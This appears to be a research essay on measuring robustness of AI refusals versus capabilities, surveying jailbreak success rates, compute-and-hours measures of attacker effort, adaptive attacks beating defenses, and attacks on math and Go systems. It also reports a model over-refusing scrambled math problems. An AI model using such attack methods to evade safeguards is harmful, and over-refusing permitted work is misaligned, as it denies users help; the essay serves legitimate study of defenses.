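Researchers who study image classifiers, programs that name the object in a photograph, allow for starting levels in another way. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one classifier whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on a new set of photographs and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate on the new photographs, but it has lost 14 percentage points, compared with 5 for the first.

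Taori and colleagues tested 204 classifiers that recognize the categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. For several new sets of photographs, accuracy on the old set predicted accuracy on the new one very well, along a straight line when they plotted both as log-odds. They fitted the line to ordinary models and called the accuracy it predicts β. A model's effective robustness, ρ, is how far it does better than predicted:

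ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁),

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ its accuracy on the new one. A model that loses as much as others with the same starting accuracy gets zero. Because ρ can rise even when a change to a model makes it worse on both tests, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the accuracy that the change adds on the new test.

Later work found weaknesses in the method. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images. Whichever collection supplied the starting test, the models trained on the other one looked more robust. They scored lower on a starting test that didn't match their training, so their predicted accuracy on the new test was lower too. When Shi and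 colleagues instead predicted accuracy from both starting tests together, much of the apparent advantage disappeared. In a similar comparison with another image collection, CIFAR-10, this change reduced the average effective robustness of ImageNet models on one new test from 3.9 points to 0.6. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) adds that mislabeled training data, together with irrelevant features, can break the trend or even reverse it, so that models with higher accuracy on the starting test do worse on the new one.

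A more basic difficulty in using effective robustness to compare safety with capability is that it compares a model with other models on the same behavior. If an attack made every model lose half its refusals, the fitted line would already include that loss, and a typical model would score zero. The same model could also score zero for algebra while losing almost no accuracy. It would be more informative to fit one line for algebra and one for refusals, then compare what they predict for a model that starts at, say, 95%. This would require results from many models, and the objection from Shi and colleagues would still apply if one starting test resembled the model's training more than the other.

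### Differences between the tasks

An attack is targeted if it needs one particular wrong output, and untargeted if any wrong output will do. Jailbreaks are normally targeted, since the attacker wants an answer to a specific harmful request. Making a model fail at algebra is normally untargeted, because every number except the right one counts as a failure. Untargeted attacks are usually easier, so comparing targeted jailbreaks with untargeted algebra attacks will tend to make capability look less robust than it is. Testers could correct for this by requiring a particular wrong answer in algebra, such as 41 instead of 42, or by counting any breach of the safety policy as a successful attack.

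The comparison should also separate the attacker's skill from the damage that any edit would do. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used an untargeted attack that replaces pieces of a text with whatever makes the model predict the text worst, then made random replacements in the same places. The attack disrupted the output of all six models more than the random replacements did, and the difference measures the effect of the attacker's choices. If random edits alone defeated many refusals but few algebra answers, that would be evidence that refusals are fragile even without an attacker.

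A model can pass every jailbreak test by refusing everything, but it can't pass an algebra test by giving the same response to every question. A safety test should therefore include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, and refusing those should count as a failure.

The rules for refusal are also less clear than those of arithmetic. Changing the names in a word problem doesn't change its answer, so *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) could build 677 pairs of school mathematics problems with different names or number formats but the same solutions. Rewording a harmful request can change the right response. For example, a question about a poison calls for a different reply if the user adds that a child has just swallowed some. Tran had a language model check whether edits preserved meaning. The model rated all of the formatting changes and 74% of the word changes as preserving it, but often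 rated an added persona or emotional appeal, which many jailbreaks rely on, as changing it.

Few existing safety tests avoid these problems. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that mainly tests whether an agent still behaves safely when the wording changes but the meaning stays the same. Researchers who want a safety test that matches an existing capability test will probably have to write it themselves.

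The comparison also depends on what counts as "the model". Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence from the exact configuration in use. They recommend that developers retest the affected parts after any change to a prompt, tool or policy. Jailbreak results for a model with its filters on, like those for Fable, therefore can't be compared with algebra results for a model working without aids. The counterpart of a filter in algebra might be a calculator. A fair test would include both or neither, and would count a filter blocking a harmless problem as a capability failure.

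Unequal training is the hardest difference to remove. Models learn mathematics and language from far more data than they get about refusing, which should favor capability. Taori and colleagues found that training on larger and more diverse data was the only change that improved robustness across several kinds of new photographs, though some models with a hundred times the usual data gained nothing. On the other hand, developers train refusals specifically against jailbreaks, and seldom train algebra against people who want wrong answers. If refusal turned out to be more fragile, the cause might be something about safety or simply a smaller amount of training. (Researchers can partly control for this by training a model to refuse questions on a harmless topic.)

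Soares argues that alignment generalizes less well than capability. A gap in robustness between the two would be poor evidence for this if it closed once developers put as much effort into safety training as into capability training. The cause of the gap matters little to a company deciding whether to release a product, because users will get the model with whatever training it has had.

### A protocol for a matched test

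A fair comparison on one model could go as follows.

1. Fix the system, including its prompt, tools and filters, and choose the main unit of loss before seeing any results.
2. Write safety items with a rule that a program can check, such as "never approve a refund after 30 days", and capability items of similar length and format. Include requests that the rule allows.
3. Run every item ten times without any disturbance, and keep those that the model gets right every time. An item that passes could still have a failure rate of up to about 26%, so run each one again and use the new result as the baseline.
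4. Apply the same kinds of edits to both sets, and have people who don't know the model's responses confirm that the right response is unchanged. Add random edits of the same size as a control.
5. Give the attacker equally broad goals and the same number of tries on both sets.
6. If a judge is unavoidable, have people label a sample of responses from each set, both with and without the disturbance, and estimate the judge's errors separately for each.
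7. For each set, subtract the failure rate in the new undisturbed run from the failure rate under disturbance, and compare the two differences. Report the log-odds and the recovery rate on the discarded items as well.

Each item is paired, appearing both with and without the disturbance. To calculate the margin of error, testers should resample whole items with all their versions, because twelve edits of one question are not independent. Xu and colleagues, for example, ran 300 disturbed episodes per model on each benchmark, but these came from only 25 tasks.

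The number of items depends on the size of the gap that testers want to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates of the two sets under disturbance, and undisturbed failures are rare, each set needs roughly

n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

items for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. Telling 20% from 10% takes about 200 items per set, and telling 10% from 5% takes about 430. Both figures assume perfect grading. With a judge that catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of good responses, measuring a true failure rate of 5% to the same precision would take about nine times as many items, or nearly 4,000, even if testers knew the judge's error rates exactly.

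## Attacker effort as a unit of robustness

Giving an attacker the same number of tries at algebra questions and harmful requests makes a comparison fairer, but tries can take very different amounts of effort. One try might use a disguise copied from the internet, while another takes a hundred runs of the model to prepare. Computer security accounts for this with the work factor, the effort an attacker needs to break a system. A four-digit PIN takes at most 10,000 guesses. Adding two digits multiplies the work factor by 100, although both PINs can be broken.

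For a language model, the work factor would be the effort an attacker needs to cause a failure. This measure suits a comparison of safety with capability because effort means the same thing for both.

### From tries to computation

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure the effort of jailbreaking a model in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. They imagine two models asked to write a defamatory article. One complies on the first try, and the other on the tenth. With a limit of ten tries, both have an ASR of 100%, although the second took ten times the effort.

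Running a model with N parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on L tokens (short pieces of text) takes about 2NL operations. An 8-billion-parameter model that produces 250 tokens therefore uses about 4 trillion operations, or 4 TFLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues apply this rule to everything that happens in a single try, which depends on the attack:

- A template attack picks a ready-made disguise at random. Each try costs one response from the target model and one verdict from the judge.
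- An iterative rewriting attack, PAIR, has a second model read the last refusal and reword the request, which adds the cost of running that model.
- A gradient search, GCG, works backward through the target model to find promising changes to a string of characters, then tests 128 candidate strings. One step costs about 130 times as much as running the model once on the same text.

For each limit λ on the number of tries, the risk R(λ) is the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded by then, and C(λ) is the average computation used per request. The attack stops on a request once it succeeds. Plotting R against C gives a risk-compute curve. Suppose each try takes 4 TFLOPs, and out of 100 requests the attack succeeds on 30 at the first try and another 20 at the second. After one try, the risk is 30% and the average computation is 4 TFLOPs. Only 70 requests need a second try, so after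 two tries the risk is 50% and the average is 6.8 TFLOPs.

The compute to 50% risk is the average cost at which the curve first reaches one half, 6.8 TFLOPs in this example. If the attack never gets that far within the limit, Ehghaghi and colleagues record the cost as infinite. Their other summary, average efficiency, still works in that case:

AE = (1 / C_max) · ∫ R dC,

where C_max is the average computation spent by the last try. As written, this is the average height of the curve and has no unit. The published values are per TFLOP, which takes a further division by an amount of computation. A high value means that the attack gains a lot of risk for little computation. On one model, neither rewriting nor gradient search reached 50%, but rewriting was seven times as efficient.

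### What a fixed number of tries hides

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten open models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 200 requests from HarmBench and 100 from a similar collection, JailbreakBench. They allowed up to ten tries per request and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. The models' rankings were almost identical on the two collections.

On the base version of Tulu 3, before any safety training, all three attacks eventually succeeded on every HarmBench request. Their final attack success rates are therefore identical, but gradient search used 59 TFLOPs to reach 50% risk, while templates used only 9.

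The most striking result concerns Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and a version of it with extra safety training.

| Attack | ASR before the extra training | ASR after | Compute to 50% risk before (TFLOPs) | After (TFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 86% | 83% | 21 | 25 |
| Iterative rewriting | 98% | 75% | 31 | 45 |
| Gradient search | 36% | 67% | Not reached | 189 |

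The extra training made the model harder to break by rewriting but easier to break by gradient search. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the training examples, which were attacks in ordinary language, unlike the odd strings that gradient search produces. Even under rewriting, the retrained model held up better than the original only at larger compute budgets. Whether the training improved robustness therefore depends on both the attack and the budget. Robustness also varied by type of harm. Under template attacks, reaching 50% risk on the retrained model took about five times as much compute for harassment as for cybercrime.

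Later training can also undo earlier gains in robustness. Tulu 3 was most robust after it was trained to imitate example responses. Training it next on people's preferences raised the ASR of templates from 50% to 67%, and then training it on tasks with checkable answers raised the ASR to 90%. The compute to 50% risk fell from 52 TFLOPs to 26, so the two measures agree here.

Comparisons between models of different sizes are harder to interpret. Under gradient search, reaching 50% risk took 20 times as much compute on a Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest one, which is 15 times smaller. Some of that increase reflects greater robustness, since the ASR fell from 99% to 73%. But most of it arises because each step takes about 15 times as much compute on the larger model. This problem largely disappears when testers compare two behaviors of one model.

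There are good reasons to treat the exact numbers cautiously. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) notes that gradient search normally runs for 500 steps with 512 candidates at each. The search here used ten steps with 128 candidates, which is 200 times smaller, so "not reached" is weak evidence of robustness. The judge also made mistakes. In one published example, the rewriting attack started from a request about pirated downloads, and the judge counted a harmless guide to sharing open-source software as a success. Some of the fall from 98% to 75% could come from errors like this. At the stated average text lengths, the judge alone would use about 29 TFLOPs per try, more than several of the published totals, so the ratios are probably more reliable than the totals.

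### Hours of expert work

Computation is a poor measure of the effort behind attacks that people invent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a range of harmful requests. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. For requests related to biological misuse, the first took 10 minutes to break and the second over seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, so the two would appear equally robust if it recorded only whether testers succeeded.

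The factor of 40 exaggerates the difference somewhat. The attack that broke the first system was already public, so the 10 minutes don't include the work of discovering it. For the second system, the experts had to invent their own attack.

Effort varies almost as much within a single system. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies, who leads the institute's attack team, also said that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, were 15 times easier to break.

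The institute found little connection between capability and resistance to attack. Scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how well models withstood attacks from a public competition. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much work developers put into them. If that is right, fragile refusals may reflect a company's priorities more than anything inherent in safety training.

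More recent figures are still in hours. In 2026, the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request it tried, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. For the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, "often developed within hours". The testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations and see immediately which messages the filters flagged. An outside attacker would have neither advantage and would probably need longer.

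The record since then is patchy. Anthropic did not let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Four private organizations tested GPT-6 Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. A failed search like that gives only a lower bound on the effort needed to find such a jailbreak, and only for those testers and methods.

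Expert hours also leave out the work that machines do. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute's team using a program to send a system thousands of questions until it gave a recipe for a lethal mixture. A full measure of attacker effort would report both the hours and the computation.

### The same curve for wrong answers

Testers could draw a risk-compute curve for algebra in the same way, using questions the model reliably gets right and edits that leave the correct answer unchanged. For each question, they would record the computation spent before the first wrong answer. R(λ) would then be the share of questions the model gets wrong within λ tries.

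If testers also plotted a curve for refusals, using the same model and the same kinds of attack, they could divide the compute to 50% risk for algebra by the compute to 50% risk for refusals. A ratio of ten would mean that breaking the model's algebra takes ten times as much compute as breaking its refusals. If the curves crossed, the comparison would depend on the attacker's compute budget, and testers would have to report several ratios.

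Nobody seems to have published such a pair of curves for a chatbot. The nearest experiment, discussed below, varied both the attacker's resources and the time the model spent thinking. *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024) presents curves of this kind for simpler systems. Adam Gleave's team at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, trained Pythia models of many sizes to make yes-or-no judgments, such as whether an email was spam. The attacker could add text to the end of the input, and an attack succeeded if the model was right before it and wrong after it, so no judge was needed to score the results.

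When the team plotted the log-odds of success against the logarithm of the attacker's computation, the points fell close to straight lines:

ln(R / (1 − R)) ≈ a + b · ln C.

If b were 1/2, for example, 100 times as much effort would multiply the odds of success by ten, raising a 10% success rate to about 53%. Larger models tended to have lower and flatter lines, so attackers needed more effort for each gain. But size helped only weakly. On the spam task, models had to grow about a thousandfold for the success rate to fall from around 90% to 10%.

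Training the models on examples of attacks worked better. Each doubling of the computation used for this training roughly doubled the computation an attacker needed for the same success rate, though defenders still used orders of magnitude more than attackers.

These curves show that a competence can have a measurable, and sometimes low, work factor, but they don't settle how that compares with the work factor for safety. One of the other tasks was to tell harmful responses from harmless ones, but that is also a competence, since a chatbot can recognize a harmful request and still fulfill it.

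### The best attack known

The measured effort of an attack is only an upper limit on the effort required, because someone may later find an easier one. Published results can therefore be misleading. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defenses had originally let through almost no attacks, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

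Two of the defenses are simple. One marks the text the model should trust, and the other repeats the user's request after any untrusted material. A fixed set of injection attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, while a search that kept revising its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The defenses were the same in both tests, so the higher success rate came from greater attacker effort. The team also ran a competition with over 500 participants, who found hundreds of successful attacks on the same two defenses.

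Newer models show a similar pattern. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises hardly worked on either model any more, and most of the remaining failures came from attacks that adapt. The effort an attack requires can also fall suddenly. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, a task that had previously taken its experts hours.

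Nasr and colleagues are skeptical of relying on cost at all. They argue that a defense is far less secure than a good cipher if a cluster of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, can overcome it in a day. Ehghaghi and colleagues reply in effect that real attackers have budgets and weigh cost against gain, so making attacks expensive can deter them. Both positions are reasonable for some attackers, since a day of GPU time would deter someone who wants a rude poem but not a group trying to build a weapon. Even a low cost is useful for comparing two behaviors, as long as attackers have searched equally well for ways to break each.

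The effort an attack takes per request depends on how often it is reused. If an attack takes effort F to find and u to apply, its effort per use over n uses is F/n + u. Seven hours of expert work spread over 1,000 requests comes to about 25 seconds each. An attack can also work on other models. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that strings optimized on one open model worked on 15% of requests to another, Qwen3-8B, without any search on the second model.

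Developers already make this distinction. In a draft scale for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks, Anthropic scores how easily an attacker can obtain a technique separately from how much effort it takes to use and how many kinds of task it works on. OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model, and finding a new jailbreak for each would take a great deal of effort. A fair comparison of safety and capability would also measure the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of using it, and test whether one reusable piece of text can cause many wrong algebra answers as well as many failed refusals.

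### Unequal searching

The hardest problem is that people have put much more effort into breaking chatbots' safety than into breaking their capability. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. For GPT-6 Astra, one measured part of the search took 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computation of the model under test. Governments and contractors also run their own searches, and the knowledge accumulates from one model to the next. There is no sign of a comparable campaign to make a chatbot fail at algebra, so its algebra may look unbreakable because hardly anyone has tried to break it.

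Researchers have already been attacking capability for over a decade. Gleave mentioned a count of 10,000 papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a system err, and many of these papers concern image classifiers. Accurate classifiers proved easy to fool and hard to repair, which supports the suspicion about algebra. Researchers have even found ways to beat Go programs that outplay the best humans. But these methods may not carry over to language models. Nasr and colleagues point out that the automated searches that reliably break image classifiers are slow and unreliable on language models, where skilled people often do better.

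To correct for this, testers could give the same people and programs equal time and computation to attack both behaviors, including time to develop new methods. Even then, the attackers would start with years of published jailbreaks and very little published work on causing wrong answers. Testers could exclude known jailbreaks, or plot how the effort needed to cause each kind of failure falls as the search continues. If the effort needed to cause wrong answers were still falling steeply when the search ended, the measured gap would probably be too large. If a behavior is still unbroken when the search ends, testers should record the effort needed to break it as greater than the effort used, rather than infinite.

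## Capability tests under attack and changed conditions

Much less work has gone into making language models fail at mathematics than into jailbreaking them. Since 2025, however, several teams have altered mathematics problems to see whether models would start getting them wrong, and many models did. These experiments begin to measure capability under attack, which developers' system cards do not report.

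A wrong answer to an altered problem counts against a model only if the answer key is still correct for the altered problem. Published tests vary a lot in how well they ensure this.

### Replacing a word

*MSCR* (Sun, Dai and Ye, 2025) presents the most direct attack on a chatbot's mathematics. A program goes through a question word by word and collects possible replacements from three sources: words that the target model represents in a similar way internally, synonyms from the WordNet dictionary, and the guesses of a small model that fills in blanks. It tries the replacements one at a time and stops at the first wrong answer. A commercial model then checks that the answer is wrong.

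Sun and colleagues attacked twelve open models on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH500 (harder competition problems). Every model lost accuracy, with drops on GSM8K ranging from 19 percentage points for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to 50 for a small Qwen model specialized in mathematics. On MATH500, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 30.6% to 6.6%. The attack success rate can also be calculated as a share of the questions each model originally got right, which is close to how jailbreak success is measured. On GSM8K, that rate was about 20% to 58%.

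Sun and colleagues conclude that larger models within a family are generally more robust. For Google's Gemma 3 models on GSM8K, whether this holds depends on the unit used to measure the drop in score.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost | Failure ratio | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.5% | 63.8% | 30.7 | 6.6 | 2.28 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 97.7% | 75.5% | 22.2 | 10.8 | 2.64 |
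| Gemma 3 27B | 98.1% | 77.8% | 20.3 | 11.7 | 2.69 |

The largest model lost the fewest points, but its failures multiplied the most.

Part of the loss probably comes from chance rather than the replaced words. The attack tries again with every replacement, and the models' answers were partly random. A 45-word question with three replacements per word allows 135 tries. If a model has a 0.2% chance of answering wrongly on each try, it will err at least once on 24% of such questions, even if the replacements have no effect. Some of the published failures look like chance errors, including one where a model got a question about divisors wrong after the program changed "The" to "the". Chouldechova and colleagues controlled for this in jailbreak tests by repeating the plain request as often as the disguised one, but *MSCR* has no such control.

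Some replacements also changed the problem. In one question, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increases its value by 150%, so he makes $70,000. The program changed "by 150%" to "to 150%". Gemma 3 27B then answered $65,000, which is right if the 150% applies to everything Josh spent, but the paper lists it as a failure. The method also allows antonyms among its first candidates, and replacing "more" with "less" would change the correct answer to most word problems.

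Word-replacement attacks often produce flawed test questions. Wang, Xu and colleagues had people check the output of existing attack programs when they built *AdvGLUE* (2021), a set of altered language questions. About 90% of the altered questions either had a new meaning or misled the people as well.

Sun and colleagues also gave two OpenAI models the questions they had altered to make Gemma 3 27B fail. On GSM8K, o3's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 81.5%, and GPT-4o's from 96.3% to 79.1%. On MATH500, o3 fell from 98.2% to 91.4%, and GPT-4o from 76.0% to 68.2%. Repeated tries can't explain these drops, because the program did not search against either model. Faulty edits might explain them, since an edit that changes the correct answer will make any careful model look wrong. On the altered GSM8K questions, o3 got 18.5% wrong, not far below Gemma's 22.2%, although the search had selected the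 edits for their effect on Gemma. The gap was much wider on MATH500, where o3 got 8.6% wrong and Gemma 25%, so faulty edits may be less common there.

Replacing a word can probably make a good model fail some school mathematics problems, but the published failure rates are too high by an unknown amount.

### Changing the numbers

*Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) changes the numbers in a problem but keeps the reasoning the same. A program writes the problem as a formula, checks that the formula gives the known answer, then picks new numbers and calculates the new answer. In one example, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. In the new version, she sells to 30 friends and then a fifth as many, for a total of 36.

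Deliberately changing a problem so that its right answer also changes is a small distribution shift rather than a perturbation in the usual sense. It tests whether a model can solve the same kind of problem again. The safety counterpart would be to replace one nerve agent with another in a harmful request and see whether the model still refuses.

The team started from questions that GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, had answered correctly. Only 39% of the GSM8K questions passed the checks after editing. The others often failed because a quantity appears more than once in a story and every mention has to change. On the 732 that remained, GPT-OSS scored 87.8%, DeepSeek-R1 70B 80.6% and Gemma 4 31B 74.2%. On MAWPS and MultiArith, two collections of shorter and more uniform problems, all three models scored above 96%.

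Barker and colleagues report the GSM8K results as drops from 100%, by 12 points for GPT-OSS, 19 for DeepSeek-R1 and 26 for Gemma. GPT-OSS had answered the original versions of these questions correctly, but the other two models may have failed some of them. Over all 2,000 original questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.0% and Gemma 81.4%, so their true losses could be as small as 2 and 7 points. The losses are probably somewhat larger, because questions that GPT-OSS gets right are likely to be easier than average.

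Even the figure for GPT-OSS is a little too high, because the model had answered each original question correctly once and would have missed some of them on a second try. Its error rate on the originals was just under 6%, so if the 732 questions are typical, such misses explain at most half of its 12-point drop.

Gemma's baseline is also odd. In the word-replacement experiment, Gemma 3 27B got 98% of unaltered GSM8K questions right, whereas the newer and larger Gemma 4 got 81% here. Barker and colleagues acknowledge that some answers may have been cut off or unreadable to their program. Such failures are weak evidence about arithmetic ability, and they could affect the altered questions too.

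### Scrambling the text

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko et al., 2026) tests whether models can still do mathematics when the text is in an odd encoding, like those used in some jailbreaks. It rewrites the problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, in 13 ways. Some edits are mild, such as reversing the order of the sentences. Others spell each word backward, mix the problem letter by letter with a second one, or write it in a zigzag across a grid. The prompt explains how to decode the text when decoding is needed.

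A program can undo each edit exactly, which gives much better assurance than *MSCR* does that the answer is unchanged.

Accuracy fell by an average of only 3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, two frontier models from early 2026. For these models, an odd encoding mostly leaves mathematical competence intact, as people who cite encoded jailbreaks tend to assume. There were exceptions. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth across the grid in rows, but 65% when it ran up and down in columns.

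The open models did much worse, with average drops of up to 54%. Qwen3-30B solved none of the problems mixed letter by letter. This edit breaks up the tokens that models read, which often contain several letters.

The open models' results depend on both decoding a problem and then solving it, all within 32,000 tokens. On problems written around the edge of a rectangle, the small model Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens and solved none. In a second experiment, Golikov and colleagues removed the need for decoding by giving models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scoring only the last. All the open models still lost accuracy, while the commercial models were less affected.

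Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, nearly as much as the weakest open models, but its loss came from refusing most of the prompts that involved rearranged symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's safety filters misclassified the scrambled problems as jailbreaks or prompt injections.

A capability test has to count these refusals as failures because the user gets no solution, but they don't show that Claude was unable to do the mathematics. They are the opposite of a successful jailbreak, in which the model helps when it should refuse. If the suspected cause is right, both mistakes could come from a safeguard that responds more to a request's appearance than to its content. In that case, the scrambling exposed a weakness in safety behavior that appeared as a loss of capability only because the test was about mathematics.

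These edits were the same for every model, and the scores are averages over 8 or 16 tries per problem. The scores are therefore comparable with refusal rates under fixed encodings, but not with the results of an attack that adapts until it succeeds. All three commercial models now have stronger successors, which may do better.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

The clearest example of an adaptive attack defeating a capability comes from the board game Go. KataGo is a free program that plays far better than the best humans. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. During training, the adversary could use KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. Training the adversary took about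 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The adversary is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it easily. It beats KataGo by letting it form a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and losing the ring decides the game. The same adversary also won some games against other leading programs it had never played. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based opponent without a computer's help.

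Repairing the weakness proved difficult. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defenses:

- KataGo's developers had trained it on positions, constructed by hand, that contained the trick.
- The researchers trained a defender and an adversary against each other over many rounds.
- They also trained a program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer.

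Some of the defenses stopped known attacks, but newly trained adversaries won 91%, 81% and 78% of games against the three programs respectively. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring.

This history closely resembles that of jailbreaks, which keep returning in new forms after being patched. The LessWrong post on inner misalignment treats this as evidence that models learned only narrow substitutes for the intended rule. KataGo shows the same pattern in a pure capability. Its training signal was correct, since the rules of Go determine who has won, and it had played an enormous number of games. It still seems to have learned a substitute for the rule that decides when a group of stones is safe. So recurring jailbreaks are weak evidence that alignment generalizes worse than capability.

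The KataGo case shows that excellent average performance doesn't guarantee robustness against a dedicated attacker, but chatbots' algebra may not be as easy to break. A Go adversary can respond to every move of a long game, and this one had access to KataGo's network. Someone who rewords an algebra question for a chatbot has much less to work with.

### Tests made from earlier failures

Training a new adversary for each model takes a lot of compute, so many researchers instead use fixed collections of questions that earlier models got wrong. One of the best known is *Adversarial NLI* (2020), or ANLI, by Nie, Williams and colleagues. They showed people a short passage and asked them to write a statement that a language model would misjudge. The model had to decide whether the statement followed from the passage, contradicted it, or did neither. Other people then confirmed the correct answer.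 The team did this in three rounds, using stronger models in the later ones.

The test set contains only questions that fooled the model in use at the time, so BERT, the model from the first round, scores zero on that round's test. That score does not measure how often BERT fails on ordinary questions, or how many statements people had to write to find one that fooled it. *AdvGLUE* has a similar design, except that 14 attack methods produced the altered questions and people removed the faulty ones.

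For any later model, the questions in ANLI and AdvGLUE are simply difficult, because nobody wrote them with that model in mind. Scores should therefore rise as models improve in general, and they do. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues, combined each model's results on many capability benchmarks into a single score, then checked which safety benchmarks correlated with that score. Results on ANLI and AdvGLUE followed general capability closely, but resistance to jailbreaks did not.

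Tests of robust capability and robust safety differ in method as well as subject, so their results may not show that only robust capability arrives by itself as models improve. ANLI and *AdvGLUE* use the same questions for every model, whereas many jailbreak tests search for attacks that work on the particular model under test. Such searches have succeeded against KataGo despite its strength and against image classifiers despite their accuracy, while fixed jailbreaks hardly work any more on recent models such as Claude Fable 5. The split in *Safetywashing* may therefore reflect the difference between fixed and adaptive tests more than the difference between capability and safety. To find out, researchers would need to correlate general capability with resistance to an adaptive attack on mathematics.

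### Agents and everyday disturbances

Capability can also fail when there is no attacker. Customers phrase the same request differently, and websites go down. Rabanser and colleagues measured how 15 AI models cope with such things when they work as agents, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that involve web browsing and files, and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. (The original τ-bench set had 50 airline tasks, but another team had found errors in 24 of them.)

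Their robustness score is the share of accuracy that an agent keeps when conditions change:

R = min(Acc₁ / Acc₀, 1),

where Acc₀ is its accuracy under normal conditions and Acc₁ its accuracy under changed ones. An agent that falls from 60% to 54% scores 0.9. The team calculated this for three kinds of change: random faults in the agent's tools, with a probability of 20%; new formats for the tools and their data; and five paraphrases of each task.

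Princeton University's *Benchmark: GAIA*, part of the team's online tracker, reports GAIA scores for 15 agents. On average, tool faults reduced accuracy by 3% of its original value, new formats by 2%, and paraphrasing by 18%. Paraphrasing reduced accuracy by 12% for the most accurate agent and 34% for the least accurate. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and some may have dropped a detail that mattered. Still, rewording substantially reduced capability even though nobody chose the wording to cause harm. Rewording is also one of the simplest ways to get past a refusal, so capability and refusals both depend on how a request is phrased.

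Consistency is a separate matter. If p is the share of runs in which an agent completes a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

C = (2p − 1)².

This measure is 1 if all runs of a task end the same way and 0 if half succeed. With the team's five runs per task, a single different result lowers it to 0.36. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task with any difference in results, and the team corrected it after readers pointed out the mistake. Other measures compare the steps an agent takes in each run. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action each time, but in a different order.

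An agent that always fails has perfect outcome consistency. On GAIA, the agents with the lowest accuracy (12.9%) and the highest (79.2%) both had an outcome consistency of 0.84. For a comparison with refusals, pass^k divided by pass@1 is better because it counts only successes that repeat in all k runs.

Overall reliability is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and well-judged confidence. It lags accuracy most clearly on GAIA, where the agent with 79.2% accuracy has a reliability of 0.84 and an agent with only 25.7% accuracy has 0.82. According to the tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench. GPT-5.5 scores 0.89 on τ-bench and 0.79 on GAIA, according to Princeton University's *Agent: GPT-5.5*.

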